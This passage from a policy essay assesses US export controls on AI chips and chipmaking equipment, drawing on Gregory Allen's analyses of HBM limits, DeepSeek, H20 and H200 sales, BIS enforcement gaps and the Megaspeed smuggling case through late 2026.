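The biggest change concerned high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep AI processors from sitting idle. The earlier rules had limited processors but left most HBM sales alone, and Huawei could buy it from Samsung for its own Ascend AI chips. BIS now limited memory bandwidth density, which is the gigabytes a memory stack delivers per second divided by its area in square millimetres. Allen gave the limit as 3.3, but the rule requires a licence starting at 2, with an exception for stacks below 3.3 that meet certain conditions. Chinese companies could still buy HBM2, which dates from 2016,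 but nothing newer, and only directly from the manufacturer and not for AI chips. The foreign direct product rule also applied to Samsung and SK Hynix because they make their memory with American machines.

The new equipment measures had three main parts:

- **More machines.** BIS restricted advanced tools for making the vertical connections inside HBM. It also restricted tools that help with multipatterning, the repeated printing by which SMIC gets 7 nm chips out of older lithography machines.
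- **More foreign machines.** The foreign direct product rule now reached chipmaking equipment that contains even one chip made with American tools. Allen thought this could in theory cover every such machine in the world. Japan and the Netherlands got exemptions for shipments from home because they had controls of their own, but South Korea did not.
- **More names.** BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List, most of them Chinese toolmakers and their subsidiaries. Allen took this as a sign that officials no longer trusted rules based on what a buyer says it will do with a machine.

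On the day of the release, Allen discussed the rules on the ChinaTalk podcast with its host, Jordan Schneider, and Dylan Patel of the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis. Schneider gave the rules a C+. Allen called them "undeniably stronger than the October 2023 update" but said that the delay and some major gaps would reduce their effect, according to the transcript, *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (Welch and Schneider, 2024).

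There is strong evidence that delay let Chinese companies stockpile. Reuters reported in late July 2024 that the United States was likely to restrict HBM, and Chinese companies were buying huge amounts of it by early August. The limits came four months later. In March 2025 Allen's industry sources said that Huawei had stockpiled enough for at least a year of production. Officials could have foreseen this, because BIS had explained in its October 2023 rule that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile machines and parts. Patel partly defended the further month's grace before the HBM limits took effect, on the grounds that Samsung was holding older memory that customers such as Nvidia no longer wanted, and an immediate ban would have left it with stock it could not sell elsewhere.

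Allen's most serious objection was to the treatment of CXMT and XMC, the only two Chinese companies with a credible path to advanced HBM. CXMT, China's strongest DRAM maker, was not on the Entity List. XMC was on the list, but BIS gave it a new exemption that let it keep buying many machines for making older chips. Allen expected XMC to buy the machines for that stated purpose and later use them to make HBM. Since the controls were meant to deny China this memory, he found it "baffling" that BIS had spared the companies most likely to make it.

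He also thought the rules were so late and so full of exceptions because the Commerce Department, the other departments, industry and foreign governments all had to agree on them. This process produced one update a year, while Chinese buyers looked for loopholes constantly. He advised both the outgoing and the incoming administration to make controls faster, simpler and more frequent.

This advice conflicts with Allen's insistence since 2022 that the controls need allied support, because allies take time and want concessions. The failure to list CXMT may be an example, since Japan argued hard against listing the company, according to one unconfirmed report. Schneider proposed that the US stop negotiating and use the foreign direct product rule and billion-dollar fines to force foreign companies to comply. Allen has not gone that far, though he appreciated how much the December rule extended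 the US power to compel them.

### DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released R1, a model roughly as good as the best American ones of mid-2024. Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a day. Many commentators concluded that the controls had failed, or that good models no longer needed many chips. Allen addressed both conclusions in his March report and in his April 8 testimony to a House committee, *DeepSeek* (2025), and found some merit in the first but none in the second.

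The second rested largely on a figure of $5.576 million. DeepSeek's paper on V3, the model underlying R1, reached it by assuming a rent of $2 an hour for 2,788,000 hours of computing on H800 chips. Commentators compared this with the hundreds of millions that American companies were said to spend on a model. Allen objected that the figure covers only the final, successful run. It leaves out the hundreds of experiments from which DeepSeek learned how to do that run, and the cost of serving users afterwards. He said that it also leaves out the fine-tuning that follows the main training, but the paper does count a small amount of this for V3. The figure is also a rental price, and DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, owned its chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that the two companies had spent $1.63 billion on servers. That sum paid for much more than one model, so it isn't a fair price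 for V3 either, but it does show that DeepSeek was an expensive operation.

Allen attributed the first conclusion, that the controls had failed, mostly to the A800 and H800 loophole. DeepSeek had trained V3 on chips that the 2022 rule let Nvidia sell. Ben Thompson of Stratechery had noticed that many of DeepSeek's inventions were ways to cope with slow links between chips, the one thing Nvidia had degraded in the H800. Allen considered this strong evidence that DeepSeek had used H800s.

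Some critics argued that the shortage of chips had forced DeepSeek to become efficient. Allen replied that every leading laboratory was already trying to improve efficiency, and that DeepSeek's gains were in line with the existing trend. He said the critics also ignored how far ahead China might have been with unlimited chips. He added that Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so each one it did not sell to China went to another customer, usually an American one. Allen also quoted DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

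These replies answer the claim that chips no longer matter well, but they are weaker as a defence of the controls. Allen credits the loophole for DeepSeek's success and the controls for its difficulties, and almost any result would fit that account. His figures for the H800 illustrate the problem. In 2023 he reported that the degraded chips made training 10 to 30 percent less efficient. In 2025 he cited Liang as saying that Chinese companies needed two to four times the computing power, and attributed this to the H800. A small handicap would mean that the 2022 rule did little to DeepSeek, while one as large as Liang's figure would mean that the loophole explains less of its success. High-Flyer had also bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before any rule restricted them.

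Allen expected the controls to matter most in the next few rounds of growth, when leading models would need ten or a hundred times more computing power. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a comparison of Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans from late 2025, supports him so far. It put the best American AI chips at about five times the power of Huawei's best, rising to seventeen times by 2027, and noted that Huawei's next chip would be weaker than its current one. Balbontin (2025), in *Backfire*, a paper for ITIF, argued that the controls had made Huawei more innovative. Both could be right, since Huawei makes many things besides AI chips.

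### Selling the H20 and the H200

Allen noted in December 2024 that the new rules left the H20 legal. The HBM limits did not apply to memory already attached to a processor, so Nvidia could sell China a chip with better memory than Huawei could legally buy. He reported that Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI had proposed banning the H20, but he did not endorse the proposal.

In April 2025 the second Trump administration did what Erdil wanted and told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence. In July it reversed itself and said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. On December 8, President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200, this time for a 25 percent share. This was a far larger concession, because the H200's total processing performance is about 15,800, more than three times the 2023 limit and nearly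 seven times that of the H20.

Officials argued that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips will stay dependent on American technology. Like the critics of September 2022, they argued that a ban helps Chinese rivals such as Huawei grow. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick added that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, an argument that does not apply to the H200. Nvidia had been making the commercial argument for years. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, had warned that the controls risked "spurring the development of an ecosystem that's led by competitors."

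Allen had made a similar point in his earlier report on the Mate 60, where he wrote that if the rules degraded Nvidia's chips too much, Chinese companies would rationally switch to Huawei's. By 2025 he gave this argument much less weight. His fullest answer to the case for selling came on December 2, six days before the H200 announcement, in testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025). He does not name either chip there, but he responds to the arguments about revenue and dependence, partly by repeating the comparison with nuclear submarines from his 2024 study.

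His best new evidence was Huawei's early history in AI chips. Huawei launched a 7 nm AI chip in 2019, before Nvidia had one. Beijing had ordered government agencies to remove foreign technology within three years, and Huawei was ready to take the business, but in 2020 the first Trump administration cut it off from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made its chips. On this account, export controls saved Nvidia's position in China. The case does not clearly show what Beijing would have done without US pressure, since it gave its order after Washington had already acted against ZTE and Huawei. But even though Chinese buyers could still get every Nvidia chip at the time, Beijing was not content to depend on them.

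Allen also told the senators it was possible, "perhaps even likely," that the first cluster of a million AI chips would have been built in China without the Biden administration's ban. This is a guess, although Chinese executives have said that they lack chips more than anything else. His point about scarcity is easier to check, and the Trump administration partly accepted it. When BIS wrote the H200 policy into its rules in January 2026, it required exporters to certify that sales to China would not leave American customers short.

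The Chinese government then did much to weaken the case for selling. It had reportedly told companies to buy fewer Nvidia chips as early as August 2024, when the H20 was freely available. In 2025 its regulators questioned the H20's security and discouraged purchases, and Nvidia's H20 sales in the quarter to October were only about $50 million. In February 2026 Nvidia said it had still earned nothing from the H200 in China and did not know whether Beijing would allow the chips in. Officials in Washington had assumed China would accept dependence on US chips if they were good enough, but Allen had said it would not.

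The same events also weaken the most urgent argument against selling, because chips that Beijing keeps out cannot train Chinese models. Nvidia can also reply that Beijing became this wary only after years of American restrictions. Allen answers that China's wish for independence is now fixed, so lifting the restrictions would give it better chips without changing its plans.

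## Where does he say enforcement fails, and has he been right?

Allen's 2022 report, which CSIS published four days after the October rule, warned of three enforcement problems. Chinese-owned companies outside China could still buy AI chips and smuggle some of them home. The Entity List grew too slowly to keep up with shell companies, which hide the real buyer. And BIS had too little money, too few staff and too little help from the intelligence agencies.

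All three problems were in the news by November 2026, largely because of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and rented many of them to Chinese customers. Allen had identified the right weak points, but the remedy he has argued for most, a better-funded BIS, would have fixed only some of them.

### A small office with old software

Allen thought the shortage of resources was perhaps the most important gap. The controls were costing China and Russia tens of billions of dollars, so both could profit enormously by evading them, and he assumed both were spending more on evasion. Congress had raised BIS's budget, but most of the increase went to unrelated new duties, such as policing imports of Huawei technology and exports of small firearms.

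In November 2022 Allen published a study of BIS's data tools with his CSIS colleagues Emily Benson and William Reinsch, which he summarised for the US-China commission in April 2023. Current and former staff had told him that the main databases for monitoring trade crashed routinely and did only a fraction of what analysts needed, so the analysts worked mostly with Google searches and Microsoft Excel. He wanted software that could link hundreds of billions of government and public records. Such software might show, for instance, that an Eastern European "tractor manufacturer" had the same phone number as a company supplying engines to the Russian military.

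The proposal came to $44.6 million a year:

- $25 million, for five years, for the new technology and the staff to run it
- $18.4 million for 48 more enforcement positions
- $1.2 million for secure offices where those people could do classified work

The second item follows from the first, because better software would turn up more suspicious companies when BIS's agents already had more leads than they could inspect. Allen forecast that analysts would become five to ten times more productive, and he based his cost estimate on similar projects at other agencies.

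He returned to the subject before the 2024 election in CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*. BIS then had fewer than 600 employees and just under $200 million a year to oversee every American export with both civilian and military uses. His earlier proposal would have raised that budget by less than a quarter. The Information, a technology news site, had found at least eight networks smuggling AI chips into China, each with deals worth more than $100 million. Allen again asked for skilled staff, agents and data tools. He also wanted the intelligence agencies to resume their Cold War role in export enforcement, which had produced good results according to declassified CIA documents.

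BIS asked Congress for more money. In Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025), a former head of BIS's Los Angeles field office said the increase would let the agency investigate faster and look at more exporters. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes other difficulties, including heavy staff turnover and a long government shutdown, during which BIS took longer to process licences.

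BIS can still punish a company severely once it has a case. In February 2026 it announced a $252 million settlement over chipmaking equipment that had reached a listed Chinese company through a South Korean subsidiary, according to Alvarez & Marsal (2026), a consulting firm. That was the legal maximum and more than BIS's 2024 budget.

Finding the cases is harder, and Allen's argument for better data looks strong here. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. OBON, a Bangkok firm, had reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of them. Grunewald (2026) pointed out in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that those servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity in a country with only a few hundred. An analyst who could compare shipping records with electricity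 capacity might have questioned the orders much earlier.

### Shell companies and a slow list

In his March 2025 report on DeepSeek and Huawei, Allen wrote that Huawei had used shell companies to get TSMC to make its AI chips, though TSMC had been off limits to Huawei since 2020. This is the most damaging use of shell companies he has described. Unnamed government officials told CSIS that TSMC had produced more than 2 million dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip, for Huawei's Ascend 910B. The newer Ascend 910C combines two of these dies, so Huawei had enough for about a million chips, before losses in assembly. If the officials' figure is right, the scheme did much to make up for SMIC's poor output in China.

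In January 2025 the Biden administration responded with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. A factory must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless the designer is on an approved list or the factory can show otherwise. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), warned in May 2026 that BIS had not made clear whether it was enforcing the rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026). That November, BIS reduced the ways a factory can overcome the presumption.

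Allen complained that a Chinese organisation could switch shell companies in days or weeks, while BIS had not added even Cambricon, a leading Chinese designer of AI chips, to the Entity List in time for the October 2022 rule. He hoped that a companion rule, which let BIS block exports to a suspicious company within 60 days, would speed up the process.

The Megaspeed case shows how slow the process still was. Nvidia reportedly put the company on its internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but BIS did not add it to the Entity List until November 23, 2026, seventeen months later. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), the Commerce Department held up the listing for months even though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others were pressing for it, so lack of staff does not seem to explain the delay. The listing may also have achieved little. In Raw Story's *'Zero effect!'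 Expert spots critical flaw in Trump admin's toothless chips crackdown* (2026), McGuire says that it "has ZERO effect" because the department left out the key provision.

### What allies can do

Even a fast and well-funded BIS needs other governments' help, because many of the goods China wants come from their companies. In the March 2025 CSIS paper *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, Allen and Isaac Goldston, a research associate there, compared the legal powers of the main chipmaking countries.

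| Type of control | United States | Allies |
|---|---|---|
| Listed goods | Can add goods alone, target China and reach foreign-made products | Can add goods alone, but have no real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule |
| Named buyers | Entity List | The EU has to use sanctions; Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have narrower powers |
| Uses of unlisted goods | Covers advanced chipmaking in China | Mostly limited to military uses and weapons of mass destruction |
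| Services by citizens | Covers help for advanced chipmaking in China | Limited to weapons of mass destruction |

Most allies built their export control systems around international agreements on weapons. The main one for technology with civilian and military uses, the Wassenaar Arrangement, needs the consent of every member, including Russia, and can take three years to add an item. Its founding document also rules out targeting a particular country.

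Yet Allen and Goldston did not mainly blame allies' laws. The Netherlands restricted chipmaking equipment in 2023 under an existing EU regulation that allows controls for public security, and Japan restricted 23 types of equipment under a 1949 act. South Korea and Taiwan limit help for Chinese chipmakers through laws outside their export control systems. Where allies have done less than Washington wanted, the cause may be weak enforcement, unwillingness or poor American diplomacy.

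Export controls that only list restricted goods also leave gaps. In 2019 Japan tightened its rules on selling certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, and Japanese companies legally moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries. Japan could not stop them because it had nothing like the foreign direct product rule. China, by contrast, has passed at least five laws since 2020 to strengthen its economic weapons, and now has its own version of the Entity List.

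Congress may force a resolution to some of this. In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, which CFR published on December 5, McGuire (2026) expected Congress to pass the MATCH Act by the end of the year. The act would ban exports to China of all immersion lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML.

### The gap for Chinese companies abroad

In 2022, US export controls did not depend on who owned a company. A Chinese-owned data centre in India could buy chips that an American-owned data centre in China could not. Allen imagined Chinese cloud companies ordering 10 percent more chips than they needed for dozens of foreign sites and smuggling the surplus into China.

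BIS closed this gap with its October 2023 update. From November 17, sellers needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever it operated.

The gap reopened in May 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration had issued the rule that January, requiring licences for advanced chips worldwide and including the requirement for Chinese companies abroad. According to FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), the Commerce Department did not say whether the older requirement still applied, and orders from Southeast Asia, where many Chinese subsidiaries operate, surged over the next year.

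On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that the 2023 requirement applied. In *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring treated this as clearing up an ambiguity. McGuire said more harshly that BIS had to issue the guidance because it had not been enforcing some of its own controls. FDD's title goes further than its evidence, since restating a requirement is not an admission of failure. But FDD identified two real weaknesses. Until further notice, companies could keep using chips they had bought without a licence, and the guidance did not require chip sellers to investigate their customers more thoroughly.

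Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips that Chinese companies bought this way. Tom's Hardware relayed a claim of hundreds of thousands, while FDD said the number was unclear.

In summer 2026, Allen's show, the AI Power Podcast, reported that Nvidia had cut more than half of its authorised Asian customers and was drawing up a list of approved buyers to keep chips from reaching China through other countries. The episode's description calls this a "reversal." The episode also covered what it calls a "bruising" congressional hearing for BIS.

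Allen was right in 2022 about which companies would cause enforcement problems, but his smuggling scenario was too complicated. A Chinese company with a data centre in Malaysia has little need to smuggle chips home, because its engineers can use them over the internet.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed could buy chips for a Chinese customer without being Chinese-owned, at least on paper. According to New York Times reporting that McGuire cites, a new Singapore company took ownership of Megaspeed three weeks after the October 2023 rule, and Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider four days later. Megaspeed had no customers and no experience running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. The Chinese technology group Alibaba then promised to become its main customer, lenders supplied billions of dollars, and Megaspeed bought chips that sellers could ship to a Singapore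 company without a licence.

Grunewald separates two ways Chinese companies get restricted chips. One is remote access, in which they rent computing power from a company outside China that owns the chips. This was generally legal as long as neither the owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China. The other is smuggling the chips, which is illegal.

The evidence that Megaspeed provided remote access is strong, but the evidence that it smuggled chips is weaker. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia checked at the US government's request, it found about 86,000. Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, and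 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had "counted every one." Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips.

The case became a scandal in November 2026, when Huang admitted to a relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), a senior Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Nvidia began investigating its chief executive on November 8, and he resigned at the board's request, but he had returned by the time he testified to the Senate on December 3. Singapore's government said it had insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over the server purchases, though its other investigations continue, according to CNN reporting in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls* (2026).

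Jensen Huang, who had long said there was no evidence of chip smuggling, told the senators that he probably became aware around 2025 that some chips might be reaching China. He said he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting any, and that he could not answer for companies that bought chips from his customers. He did not tell the senators how many chips Megaspeed had received. McGuire called the episode "a massive compliance failure" at Nvidia and considered it a warning against relying on companies to police their own sales.

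The Commerce Department's role is also in dispute. Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the officials investigating Megaspeed. Rhodium Group cites reports that the department then paused its inquiry, while Grunewald notes that the Justice Department took over the case. The handover could have been routine or a result of Nvidia's influence, and the public evidence does not show which.

### How many chips?

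The research group Epoch AI used indictments and investigative reports to estimate that between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2025, CNN reported. According to The Information's sources, Alice Huang alone helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 chips over a longer period, some of which may overlap with Megaspeed's purchases.

Using a different method, SemiAnalysis estimated in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China. At 1.5 kilowatts a chip, including cooling and networking, that would be about a million chips. Part of its evidence is that China records 75 times more servers, by value, arriving from Taiwan than Taiwan records sending to China. The gap is less suspicious than it sounds, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where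 it was first shipped, so any server that passes through Malaysia creates a mismatch. Many of these servers are also ordinary ones that anyone may sell to China.

Prices are better evidence, because servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for an ordinary server. Some could have contained H200s, which the United States had begun to license, but Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China. At eight to a server and $400,000 a server, those would account for about $2 billion, while Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion in suspicious trade in 2026. Large-scale smuggling therefore seems very likely, though nobody knows the total.

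### The November 2026 rule

BIS released its rule on remote access on November 15, a week after Nvidia opened its investigation. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. The announcement does not mention Megaspeed. It describes the rule as a response to the growth of cloud computing, which had made it easier to get around limits on physical shipments.

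Exporters now need a licence if they know chips are going to a data centre that will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. Sellers must also check who directly or indirectly owns their customers, which might have exposed Megaspeed. Chip exports to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, including Singapore, now need a licence too, which gives officials a chance to stop suspicious orders before they ship. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt from this requirement if exporters report the sales.

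The Bureau of Industry and Security left itself considerable discretion. It reviews remote-access applications case by case, without a presumption of denial. It exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. It also relies on what the seller knows, a weakness Allen had criticised in the equipment controls.

Chinese companies inside the United States are another problem. McGuire notes that sellers need no licence to supply Aivres, the American affiliate of the listed Chinese server maker Inspur, and that Aivres had been one of Megaspeed's main suppliers. Nanos and colleagues add that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

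The rule still had an immediate effect. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, banks suspended loans, and data centre operators with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips.

### Money, rules and political choices

More money would help BIS inspect warehouses, trace the owners of shell companies and notice orders that make no commercial sense. It could not have stopped Megaspeed from renting chips to Alibaba, because that was generally legal until the rules changed. It also would not have made the Commerce Department clarify the status of the 2023 requirement in May 2025, which needed only a short notice, or list Megaspeed sooner. The department also published and then paused the Affiliates Rule, which would extend Entity List restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed ones. It would have addressed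 Allen's concern about shell companies more directly than a larger staff would.

Some people doubt that any realistic effort can succeed, because chips are small and valuable, smugglers need only one careless country, and a Chinese company that rents chips never has to move them. The title of a CFR podcast in which Sebastian Mallaby interviewed McGuire, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, states this view bluntly. Allen's own work supports part of it. He told the US-China commission in 2023 that chipmaking equipment was the easiest thing to control, because the machines are large and expensive and need constant service. He also said that China evaded the limits on chips most flagrantly and "too often succeeds."

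But controls can leak badly and still matter. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power. If so, the leaks have been enormous, but closing them would also set China back a great deal. Rhodium Group similarly calculates that strict enforcement, together with an end to H200 licences, would widen the American advantage in computing power in 2027 from six times to twelve times. That estimate doesn't show whether the government can enforce the controls that strictly. By 2030, in the same scenario, the advantage could range from five to seventeen times, depending mostly on how many chips China can make itself. The controls on chipmaking equipment, which Allen thought easiest to enforce, are therefore especially important.
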